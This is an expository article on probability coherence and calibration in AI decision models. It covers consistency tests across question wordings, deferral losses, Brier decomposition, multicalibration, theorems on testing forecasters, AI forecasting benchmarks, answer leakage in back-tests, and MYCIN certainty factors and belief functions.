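The law of total probability is a harder test when the model has to infer B from evidence. Potash (2026) tested seven models this way in *Latent Coherence*. In one problem, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model sees how often each source has been right before. One source is a newspaper that may be careful (B) or careless. The exact probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

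Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the total calculated from its answers for the parts. He measured the gap in log-odds, where a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50% and much less near 0% or 100%.

A gap could come from unstable answers or from judgments that really conflict. To separate the two, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Gaps of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average to zero, so asking again and averaging would remove them. Gaps of +0.5, +0.4 and +0.6 average to 0.5, and no amount of rewording would help. Writing r̄ for a question's average gap and σ² for the variance between wordings, the persistent part is:

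√(average of r̄² − σ²/3)

The subtraction removes the noise that remains in an average of three answers.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
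| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within 2 percentage points of their own totals on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's came mostly from noise due to rewording, while much of Gemini's persisted across rewordings. The persistent gaps differed from question to question, so a developer couldn't remove them with a fixed correction.

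All seven models did well on the synthetic problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when the prompt used phrases such as "almost always correct" and the target claim combined several smaller claims. When one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer than another wording did, its answers were no more coherent.

The intervals in the table are wide because the persistence estimates are based on 83 checks from 57 problems. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, so the ranking in the middle of the table could easily change.

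### One event, two answers, two actions

Unlike those two studies, Chen and Li's 1,000 small populations show how much incoherence harms someone who acts on the probabilities, because the exact posterior is known for each population. In the earlier example, the exact probability is about 0.694, but Jev gave 0.84 when asked a yes/no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options.

Whether this gap matters depends on the deferral rule described earlier. Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1 and deferral incurs a loss of c. If a system reports probability p for "yes", its expected loss from answering "yes" is 1 − p, so it should give that answer only if p is at least 1 − c.

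| Cost of deferral | Threshold for "yes" | Action at 0.84 | Action at 0.97 | Best action at 0.694 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | defer | defer | defer |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | defer | answer | defer |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | answer | answer | defer |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | answer | answer | answer |

With a deferral penalty of 0.10, the yes/no question leads to a loss of 0.10 and the choice question to an expected loss of 0.306. With a penalty of 0.20, both forms lead to the same wrong action.

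Chen and Li picked this example from cases where the action changed, so it isn't typical. But with the loss for deferring set at 0.10, switching between the two question forms changed Jev's action in 32.8% of the 1,000 cases. Jev's average loss was 0.097 with yes/no questions and 0.171 with choice questions, compared with 0.100 for a program that always deferred.

### Accuracy, coherence and usefulness come apart

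Chen and Li ran the same cases on three smaller systems: Kev (an open typed-decision model) and Qwen3.5-4B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The accuracy and loss columns below are for the full question, which has three or four categories. The error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the reported and exact probabilities of any event.

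| System | Error against the exact posterior | Negation gap | Gap between yes/no and choice | Average loss, deferral cost 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.235 | 0.506 | 0.063 | 0.109 |
| Jev | 0.268 | 0.093 | 0.194 | 0.134 |
| Qwen, after training | 0.320 | 0.800 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Qwen, before training | 0.374 | 0.116 | 0.214 | 0.100 |

Kev had the lowest error, but its probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to about 1.5. Jev was much better on negation but worse at giving the same answer in two formats. The two Qwen systems had the highest errors but the lowest losses, because they deferred every time. None of the four did better than a program that always deferred, but there was little to gain, since the best possible loss was 0.090. When the penalty for deferring was 0.40, Kev did slightly better than that program.

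Some of these gaps again come from the readout. Swapping the order and labels of the yes and no options cut the trained Qwen's negation gap from 0.800 to 0.440. Before that training, Qwen gave the permitted answer tokens only about 1% of its total probability, and the readout rescaled that 1% to 100%.

These are artificial problems with four groups, and three of the four systems belong to the Qwen family. Chen and Li also tried a reasoning version of Qwen, but a limit of 160 reasoning tokens stopped every response before it reached an answer. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would do with time to calculate.

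### Why agreement can hide an error and disagreement can't

If a system gives two probabilities p and p′ for an event whose right probability is q, their average error has two parts:

(|p − q| + |p′ − q|) / 2 = |p − p′| / 2 + (distance from q to the interval between p and p′)

The average error is at least half the gap between the two answers, which we can calculate without knowing q. For Jev's answers of 0.84 and 0.97, that minimum is 0.065. Any error beyond that depends on q. Here the answer closer to q is 0.146 too high, so the average error is 0.065 + 0.146 = 0.211. If both answers had been 0.97, the gap would have been zero, but the average error would have been 0.276.

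Across Chen and Li's cases, the gap between the yes/no and choice answers accounted for 11% of Kev's average error and 52% of Jev's. On these yes/no events, Kev's answers agreed with each other more often than Jev's but were less accurate, with an average error of 0.294 against Jev's 0.186.

A system can be coherent without using the question. Feng included a dummy model that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to every option. It scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than all 21 real models, but was right only 39.8% of the time.

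Disagreement is still a useful warning of error. For each of Potash's seven models, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as those with gaps of at most 0.1. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Feng reports that Paleka and colleagues also found a correlation between their consistency scores and forecasters' later Brier scores.

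But a gap doesn't show which answer to trust. When Gemini's direct answer and its total were far apart, the total was closer to the truth in 64% of cases. For Claude Haiku, it was closer in only 28%.

### Making the answers agree

For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower penalty whatever happens, so a developer might make a system's answers agree. Whether this improves decisions depends on the system and how the answers are combined.

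Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested this on labels arranged in two levels. One of the three datasets has 150 types of customer request in 10 broad categories. Joy asked Jev and Laya, a small open typed-decision model, to choose directly among all the specific labels, then to choose the broad category, and then to choose the specific label assuming each category. Multiplying a category's probability by a label's probability within that category gives a second probability for the label. Within each category, these second probabilities always add up to the category's probability.

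The direct and rebuilt probabilities disagreed widely. On the customer requests, replacing the direct probabilities with the rebuilt ones lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. In one of Jev's failures, a customer asked for help paying an electricity bill. When choosing directly, Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1.00. The dataset puts that label under banking, but Jev placed the request under utilities and gave banking a probability of 0, so the rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was also 0. Laya had more to gain because its direct choices were unstable. Listing the same 150 options in a different order changed its answer in 61.7% of comparisons.

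Dragonevskiy adjusted a language model's raw probabilities to the nearest coherent values, without any training. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases, where forcing the two to agree could make an answer less accurate.

Averaging two answers has a firmer guarantee, because it lowers the expected Brier penalty by (p − p′)²/4 compared with picking one of them at random, whatever the right probability is. But the average of 0.84 and 0.97 is 0.905, just above the threshold of 0.90 for a deferral cost of 0.10. The program would then answer "yes", with an expected loss of 0.306, whereas it would have deferred using the yes/no question alone. Over all 1,000 cases, averaging Jev's two answers gave a loss of 0.099, compared with 0.171 for the choice question and 0.097 for the yes/no question.

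## Calibration and what a forecasting record can prove

Chen and Li could measure Jev's errors because they built each case themselves and could calculate the exact posterior. Nobody can calculate the exact probability that a particular email is spam or that a ceasefire will hold until June. We see only the outcome, and one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy, because a forecast of 70% allows for the event happening or not happening. A long record is more informative, since we can compare the forecasts with how often the events happened.

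A forecaster is calibrated if the two match at every probability p that it uses. Writing p̂ for the forecast and Y for the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p

Calibration is a property of groups of forecasts, so it doesn't guarantee that any individual answer is correct, as *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) points out about Jev.

### A record of 100 forecasts

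Suppose a weather service has issued 100 forecasts of rain and used only four values.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Days with rain | Frequency of rain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.10 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45% | |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each row. Here it is 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.07.

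Most systems use too many different values for a table like this, so testers sort the forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the event happened. The calibration error depends on the choice of bins. If we use three bins, for forecasts below 20%, from 20% to 80%, and above 80%, the forecasts of 30% and 60% fall into the same bin. Their average is 45%, and it rained on 18 of those 40 days, also 45%. The two errors cancel, so the calibration error for the same 100 forecasts falls to 0.03.

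Very narrow bins can make a calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated, because each bin holds few cases. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 50% on ten days, the frequency of rain on those days will differ from 50% by an average of 12 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 days in the bin, the average difference is about 1.3 points. A calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins and the number of cases in each.

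If the weather service's 90% forecasts were exactly right, there would still be a 7% chance of rain on 24 or fewer of the 30 days. Its record therefore gives some reason to suspect overconfidence but doesn't establish it.

Testers also have to choose which probabilities to check. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* uses 15 bins of equal width and checks the probability of the top option for choice questions and the probability of "yes" for yes/no questions. Checking only the top option does not test how Jev divides the remaining probability among the other options.

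### Splitting the Brier score

The weather service has an average Brier score of 0.180. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it into three parts. Let N be the number of forecasts, nₖ the number with value pₖ, fₖ the frequency of the event in that group and f its frequency overall:

Brier score = Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²/N − Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)²/N + f(1 − f)

The first term measures calibration, and 0 is best. The second measures resolution, which is higher when the forecasts better separate days when rain is common from days when it is rare. The last measures the uncertainty of the outcomes, which no forecaster can change. The formula is exact if all the forecasts in a group have the same value.

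| Forecaster | Calibration term | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather service | 0.0070 | 0.0745 | 0.2475 | 0.1800 |
| Always says 45% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| Always right and certain | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 | 0 |

The forecaster who says 45% every day is perfectly calibrated on this record, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Calibration alone requires no knowledge of the weather beyond how often it rains. The weather service is worse calibrated but much more useful, because it usually gives high probabilities on the days when it rains.

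The split also shows how much recalibration can improve the score. If we replace each of the service's four values with the frequency observed for it, the calibration term falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.173. That 0.173 remains because the service can't tell wet days from dry ones within a group of days given the same value, and changing the value doesn't separate them.

Calibration is useful on its own. If you know nothing about a case except a calibrated forecast, your best policy is to act as though the forecast were the true probability, whatever your losses are. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, warns that calibration is sufficient only in this restricted sense, which matters particularly when the forecast goes to a human expert. A doctor who receives a calibrated forecast of 30% can also see the patient, and the frequency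 among all patients given 30% may not apply to those who look as ill as this one.

### The same model in two mailrooms

The frequencies in the table depend on which days it covers, so a calibration result applies to a forecaster on a particular population of cases. Suppose a spam filter gives both prize announcements and newsletters a 70% probability of being spam because it can't tell them apart, when in fact 90% of the prize announcements and 50% of the newsletters are spam. At a company that receives equal numbers of each, 70% of these messages are spam and the filter is calibrated. At a company where only one in ten is a prize announcement, the share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%, so the same filter is miscalibrated, even though both companies define spam the same way.

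When TypeSafe released Jev for general use in September 2026, Almeida promised "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with all of its answers. A week later, Molas (2026) replied in *Jev can't be calibrated* that the promise can't hold in general. Jev returns the same probability for the same request whoever sends it, but its customers have different data, so it may be calibrated for one customer and not for another.

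Jev's customers vary. Understanding AI's *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about* (2026) describes a personal blog where a program treats a comment as spam if Jev's probability is above 0.8, and counts about 2,000 projects on GitHub that used Jev within a week. If The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions* is right that TypeSafe trained Jev only on synthetic data, the training data differs from the data in all of these uses.

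Molas's argument is slightly too strong as stated. If a filter gave each message a probability equal to the frequency of spam among identical messages, it would be calibrated at both companies, whatever their mix of messages. The argument holds for any model that gives the same probability to cases with different frequencies, as every real model does. It also holds for a perfect model when customers label identical texts differently. If one company counts a newsletter as spam and another doesn't, no single probability for it can be right for both. Customers can remove some of these differences by including their definition of spam in the question, since Jev's probability depends on the question as well as the message.

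TypeSafe's own evidence doesn't establish whether its model is calibrated. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports that the launch post takes its reference probabilities from the largest and most expensive outside models and gives no calibration figures. Agreement with large models doesn't show that a model's probabilities match how often events occur. If the large models all overestimate the probability that a message is urgent, a model that copies them perfectly will overestimate it too.

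Independent tests support Molas, since Jev's errors go in different directions on different data.

| Test | Outcomes used as the standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 37 public datasets | Dataset labels | Choice probabilities well calibrated |
| Texas police crash reports | 2,416 human judgments | Not extreme enough |
| 1,232 banking support messages | Dataset labels | Overconfident |
| 400 rolls of a fair die | The rolls | Severely overconfident |

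On the banking messages, Jev had to choose among 77 possible customer requests. Its average confidence was 88.1%, and it was right 79.5% of the time. The calibration error was 0.086, the same as the difference between those two figures, so underconfidence in some bins offset almost none of the overconfidence in others. A confidence of 1.0 was reliable, however. Jev gave it to 41% of its answers, and 97.5% of these were right. Only 44% of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right.

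In a test that Islam quotes from a GitHub post, Jev chose face 1 on every roll of a die, with an average probability of 82.9%. Molas mentions a similar case in which Jev gave heads a probability of 0.92 for a fair coin. Differences between customers' data can't explain these failures, because each request contained all the information needed to work out the probability.

### What local labels can repair

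Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores that rank cases well, and converting them into probabilities with a few hundred labelled examples from the customer's own data. One standard conversion is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to the log-odds:

log(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × log(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the model's probability and p′ is the corrected one. Probabilities move away from one half when b is above 1 and towards it when b is below 1, while the parameter a raises or lowers them all. For example, a probability of 80% becomes about 91% if b is 1.63 and a is 0.

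For the crash reports, Islam quotes a slope of 1.63 from the audit *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*. The probabilities also overstated how common the events were, which matters to a safety office that adds them up to estimate how many reports mention, say, a driver who fell asleep. If the average probability is 3% and the true share is 2%, the office will expect 300 such reports in 10,000 when there are 200. Recalibration on human labels reduced the calibration error from 0.0231 to 0.0069 on reports that weren't used to fit it. The same audit ran two large language models on these reports and found one calibrated without correction, so the type of model doesn't determine whether correction is needed.

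Islam made a smaller repair by fitting a single temperature, as in the correction for image classifiers, to 50 of the banking messages and testing it on the rest. Over repeated splits of the data, the median error fell from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels, it fell only to 0.058. The extra labels evidently added little, since one number can't correct a scale that is accurate at the top and wrong in the middle.

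In 6.2% of the messages, Jev gave the right request a probability of exactly 0. Neither scaling nor falling back on Jev's second choice can correct these errors, because neither can distinguish the right request from the other options at 0. Jev gave no zeros in the crash audit, but they are unavoidable with 77 options, because when one answer has a probability of 1.00, the other 76 must have 0.

A correction is also specific to the population that supplied its labels. A correction that turned 83% into 17% would make Jev's answers about dice nearly right but ruin its answers about bank customers. Local labels can therefore fix part of the error for a user whose cases stay much the same, but relying on them replaces the general promise of calibrated probabilities with a promise of scores that users must calibrate themselves.

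A program that only has to make a decision doesn't need calibrated probabilities, because its threshold can be tuned on labelled examples. Jev separated prompts containing hidden malicious instructions from harmless ones very well, with an AUROC of 0.982, but a threshold of 0.5 caught only half the attacks, with no false alarms. In detecting unfair clauses in terms of service, tuning the thresholds raised the standard accuracy measure from 0.50 to 0.75.

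### Calibration within every group

Even a single customer's data contains different populations. Suppose a model assigns a 70% probability to each of 200 answers, half about English texts and half about Swahili ones. If 85 of the English answers and 55 of the Swahili ones are right, the model is calibrated overall, with 140 of 200 correct, but its probabilities are 15 percentage points too low for English and 15 too high for Swahili. Jev could realistically have this problem because it is less accurate on languages with little written material.

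Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement, multicalibration, in 2018. The tester lists groups in advance, which may overlap, and sets a tolerance α. For every group G on the list and every value p that the model uses there, apart from combinations too rare to measure, we require:

|P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p and the case is in G) − p| ≤ α

A simple procedure can achieve this. We look for a group and a value where the observed frequency differs from that value by more than α, change the model's output for those cases to the observed frequency, and repeat until none remain. Correcting a gap of size d in a share m of the cases lowers the average Brier penalty by md². In the example, correcting both languages lowers it by 0.15², or 0.0225. Every correction lowers the penalty by more than mα², and the penalty can't fall below 0, so the procedure must stop. The procedure also improves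 accuracy, because the corrected model separates English from Swahili cases that it used to treat alike.

Checking this requirement can take many labels. Measuring one frequency to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence can take about 384, so checking 50 non-overlapping groups at ten values of p can take about 192,000. The model's input must also contain enough information to determine which group a case belongs to. Multicalibration could protect Swahili speakers, but it can't solve the two-mailroom problem unless the request identifies the company.

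### What a coherent forecaster expects of its own record

All these tests use finite records. Several theorems describe what a record could establish in principle, even if it were very long. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician A. P. Dawid made three assumptions:

1. The forecaster has a joint probability distribution over an endless sequence of events, such as rain on each future day.
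2. It learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and announces the conditional probability of the next event given all the outcomes so far.
3. Someone selects days for checking by a rule that depends only on earlier outcomes. "Every day on which the forecast is between 65% and 75%" is such a rule, because the earlier outcomes determine the forecast.

Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the difference between the average forecast on those days and the frequency of rain on them will shrink to zero with probability 1. But this probability comes from the forecaster's own distribution. Someone convinced that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, independently on each toss, will always forecast 90% and be certain of being calibrated in the long run, even if the coin is fair. A coherent forecaster therefore assigns zero probability to its own permanent miscalibration,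 although such failures are common. Other people can use the theorem to test the forecaster, because if a long record is badly calibrated, the forecaster's distribution was almost certainly wrong.

The second assumption matters for AI systems because a model that forecasts elections two years away gets no feedback for two years, and the theorem doesn't cover the forecasts it makes in the meantime.

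### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A well-calibrated record is much weaker evidence for a forecaster than a badly calibrated record is against it. Any forecaster that follows a fixed rule can turn out to be badly calibrated, by the same argument that Putnam used against computable predictors. If it rained exactly when the forecast chance of rain was below 50%, every day with a forecast of 50% or more would be dry, and every other day would be wet.

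A forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly at random can become calibrated in the long run, with probability as close to 1 as we like, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved this in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). The outcomes may even depend on the forecasting method and all earlier forecasts, but not on the random choice the forecaster is currently making.

A later, simpler version of the method shows how this is possible. The forecaster uses only the values 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and keeps a record for each. Suppose that when the forecast was 40%, it rained on three more days than that forecast implied, and when the forecast was 50%, it rained on one day fewer. Today the forecaster says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4. If it rains, the record for 40% tends to get worse and the record for 50% better. If it stays dry,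 the reverse happens. The forecaster chooses these probabilities so that the two effects nearly cancel whether or not it rains, and the remaining error shrinks as the values get closer together.

The forecaster can always find either a value whose record is already right or two neighbouring values, the lower with too much rain and the higher with too little. It can't rain on fewer than 0% of the days with a forecast of 0%, or on more than 100% of the days with a forecast of 100%. So if no value's record is already right, the records must switch from too much rain to too little somewhere between the two ends.

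This forecaster never looks at the sky. It achieves calibration entirely by tracking its past forecasts and their outcomes, much like a program that keeps adjusting a model's probabilities to match recent frequencies. Such adjustment is useful, but the resulting calibration doesn't give a buyer evidence that the model understands the cases.

### Other tests, and forecasters with limited computers

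One might hope to catch the ignorant forecaster with a cleverer test. Alvaro Sandroni showed in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003) that for a very wide class of tests this is impossible. His result needs the following conditions:

1. The test takes a number of forecasts and outcomes fixed in advance, and returns "pass" or "fail".
2. The outcomes don't react to the forecasts.
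3. Whatever the true probabilities are, a forecaster who announces them passes with probability at least 1 − ε.

Then a forecaster who knows nothing about the true probabilities can choose its forecasts at random so that it passes with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, for any δ above 0, whatever the outcomes. The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If the forecaster knew how nature picks the outcomes, it could announce the true probabilities and pass with probability at least 1 − ε. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who may randomise in such a game does essentially as well by moving first as by moving second. So there is a single random method that works however nature picks the outcomes.

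The theorem shows that such a method exists, but using it may take an enormous amount of computation. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2009), Lance Fortnow and Vohra describe a test that runs quickly and that no fast ignorant forecaster can always pass, provided that certain problems are as hard as computer scientists believe.

A simplified test illustrates the idea. The forecaster predicts a string of 0s and 1s, one at a time. The first part spells out a number of several hundred digits. The forecaster fails only if the second part spells out the smaller of the number's two prime factors and the forecaster gave that whole second part a probability below 1%. A forecaster who announces the true probabilities fails at most 1% of the time, because failing requires the factor to appear when its true probability is below 1%.

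An ignorant forecaster has to assign the factor a probability of at least 1% before seeing it. If it could do this quickly, we could factor the number by using the forecaster's probabilities to generate about 100 candidates, digit by digit, and checking each by division. Nobody knows a fast way to factor large numbers, and much of modern cryptography depends on there being none. With unlimited computing power, the forecaster can find the factor and predict it, so Sandroni's theorem still holds.

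A test that requires real knowledge is therefore possible again when computation is limited. But the example is artificial, and ordinary calibration tests are no harder to pass, because the bookkeeping method above runs easily on a laptop.

A more practical solution is to compare forecasters, an approach that Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein studied in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008). Each forecaster's score is the product of the probabilities it gave to what actually happened. If one forecaster announces the true probabilities, a rival with no extra information has at most a 1 in 20 chance of getting a score 20 times as large. An uninformed forecaster therefore can't reliably beat an informed one, though they may tie if their forecasts are nearly the same. Winning the comparison shows only that a forecaster is better than its rivals.

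### AI forecasters on open questions

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown when the forecasts come in, so nobody can look up the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Others are about how a regularly published figure, such as a share price or an interest rate, will have changed by a certain date. The comparison group includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

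Forecasters don't all answer the same questions, so a raw Brier score would favour those who got easier ones. ForecastBench therefore estimates how hard each question was and adjusts the scores. In the institute's update of October 2025, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 before adjustment. The institute extended the trend in the models' scores and estimated that the models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

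The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots compete with professional forecasters. In the four quarterly tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the professionals did better on average than the combined forecasts of the best bots.

These results describe the systems of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The best of them could already match superforecasters, according to the institute's own projection, so the gap of 0.020 is not a reliable measure of current AI forecasting. An overall Brier score also doesn't distinguish a disadvantage caused by miscalibration, which recalibration could fix, from one caused by poor resolution, which it couldn't. A model that is given the market price on prediction-market questions can score well by copying it, without any forecasting skill.

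A large number of questions can also give a false sense of precision, because one election or financial crisis may decide dozens of them at once. If the errors on 500 questions have an average pairwise correlation of only 0.02, the average score is about as uncertain as one from 46 independent questions (500/(1 + 499 × 0.02)).

### Why tests on past events leak answers

Developers can't wait months for every result, so they often test models on past events and try to keep the answers hidden. These back-tests usually make the model look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), by Paleka and colleagues, examines several ways the answers leak to the model.

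The most obvious way a model can already know an outcome is from its training data. A model trained on news from March can recall the result of a February election instead of forecasting it. Testers try to use only events after the end of the training data, but the published end date may be approximate, and later rounds of training can add newer text. Telling the model to pretend that it is still January doesn't remove what it has learned.

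Search is harder to control. Many forecasting systems look for news before they answer, and testers restrict them to pages dated before the event. But such a page may contain a later correction or links to newer headlines. The search engine's ranking can also reveal the outcome, because it reflects what people later found important. If a search for a little-known politician returns many old profiles, that may be because she went on to win.

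The choice of questions can reveal answers even to a model with no access to later text. Suppose that in 2026 a tester collects questions that already have answers, and one of them asks whether a drug will win approval before 2030. If the drug hadn't won approval, the question would still be open and wouldn't be in the collection, so the answer must be yes. A forecaster who noticed this could give 100% without knowing anything about the drug. Testers can avoid the problem by including only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the outcome.

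Forecasts recorded in advance avoid all three leaks, but checking them takes time. By the time a year's questions have been decided, the developer has probably replaced the model that answered them, so the record describes the old version. Applying that record to the new version assumes that the change didn't make its forecasts worse. The same kind of assumption is needed to apply a calibration result from one customer's messages to another's.

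## Intervals, belief functions and prediction sets

A forecasting record tests single probabilities, but equal probabilities can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses and a second has never been tossed. An agent with no reason to favour either side gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss of each. If both coins then land heads, Laplace's rule of succession raises the probability of heads on the following toss to 0.5005 for the first coin and 0.667 for the second.

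The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses two ways to represent the difference between the two coins. One is to keep precise probabilities and look at how far new evidence would move them, as in this example. The other is to replace each probability with a set of probabilities, which contains only 0.5 for the tested coin and every number from 0 to 1 for the new one.

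Precise probabilities can't account for a common pattern of choices that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice makes sense only if red is more probable than blue, and the second only if it is less probable. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think these people are applying a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet may be able to manipulate the odds. Others think the choices are rational and that a single probability is too precise when there is little evidence.

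### One patient and two tests

For each alternative to a single number, a designer needs to know how a machine derives it from evidence and how to find out if it is wrong. We can compare the alternatives using a small diagnostic case.

A patient has either a bacterial or a viral infection. Among similar patients, 20% have a bacterial infection. Two tests come back positive. The first test works 60% of the time and the second a third of the time, independently of each other. A working test is positive exactly when the infection is bacterial, while a failed one is positive at random half the time.

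A bacterial infection therefore gives a positive first test with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a viral one with probability 0.2, a ratio of 4. For the second test, the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, a ratio of 2. The odds of a bacterial infection start at 1 to 4, and the two tests multiply them by 8, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or an exact posterior of 0.667.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, used certainty factors instead of Bayes' rule. It stored its knowledge as rules of the form "if this evidence, then that hypothesis", each with a factor between −1 and 1 that was positive if the evidence raised belief in the hypothesis and negative if it lowered it. According to *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), the model relied on expert physicians' estimates of how strongly a finding tended to prove or disprove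 a hypothesis.

In the original definition, the factor for favourable evidence is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

CF = (P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

The first test alone would raise our patient's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, so its factor is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. The second alone would raise it to 1/3, a factor of 0.167. MYCIN combined two favourable factors x and y as x + y − xy, which gives 0.479. Converting this back gives a probability of 0.2 + 0.479 × 0.8 = 0.583, well below the exact 0.667. The combination rule is therefore inconsistent with the definition of the factor, even when the tests fail independently.

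Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, repaired the definition by basing it on the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In one version, favourable evidence with ratio λ has a certainty factor of 1 − 1/λ. Our two tests then have factors of 0.75 and 0.5, which combine to 0.875, or 1 − 1/8, the correct value for both tests together.

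But the repair makes the model's assumptions explicit. The pieces of evidence must be independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, and the network of rules must have the shape of a tree. Heckerman says such assumptions rarely hold in practice. If both of our tests reacted to the same protein, for example, the rule would greatly overstate how much the second positive result adds.

A factor is also easy to misread as a probability. Under the repaired definition, a factor of 0.75 raises the probability of a hypothesis from 20% to 50%, but raises one that starts at 1% only to 3.9%. A physician who supplies 0.75 from experience has made no claim about how often anything happens, so a patient's records can't directly show that it should have been 0.6. Edward Shortliffe, who had devised the model with Bruce Buchanan, later joined those arguing for replacing it. In *From Certainty Factors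 to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommend belief networks, another name for Bayesian networks, as a way to overcome many of the model's limitations.

### Belief functions and Zadeh's counterexample

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that lets evidence support a group of answers without dividing the support among them. This support is called mass, and it adds up to 1. The belief in an answer is the mass on that answer alone, and its plausibility is the total mass on all groups that include it. The gap between the two is the mass on groups that include both that answer and others.

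The natural masses for our first test are 0.6 on "bacterial", because a working test proves the infection is bacterial, and 0.4 on "bacterial or viral", because a failed test proves nothing. The second test puts 1/3 on "bacterial" and 2/3 on "bacterial or viral". Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the answers that both allow. Both answers remain possible only if both tests failed, so the combined mass on "bacterial or viral" is 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.267. The belief in a bacterial infection is therefore 0.733, and the plausibility is 1.

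The exact probability of 0.667 lies outside this range because the calculation left out the base rate and what a positive result implies about the test. Most patients have viral infections, for which a working test is negative, so a positive result makes it more likely that the test has failed. After a positive result, the probability that the first test worked falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Adding the base rate as a third source gives a belief of 0.484, still not 0.667, because the masses don't account for the fact that a failed test is positive only half the time.

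Reading 0.733 as a lower bound on the frequency of bacterial infection is an error that following up enough patients could reveal. If belief measures only how far the evidence supports an answer, as a defender of belief functions might reply, then no record of outcomes could show the figure to be wrong.

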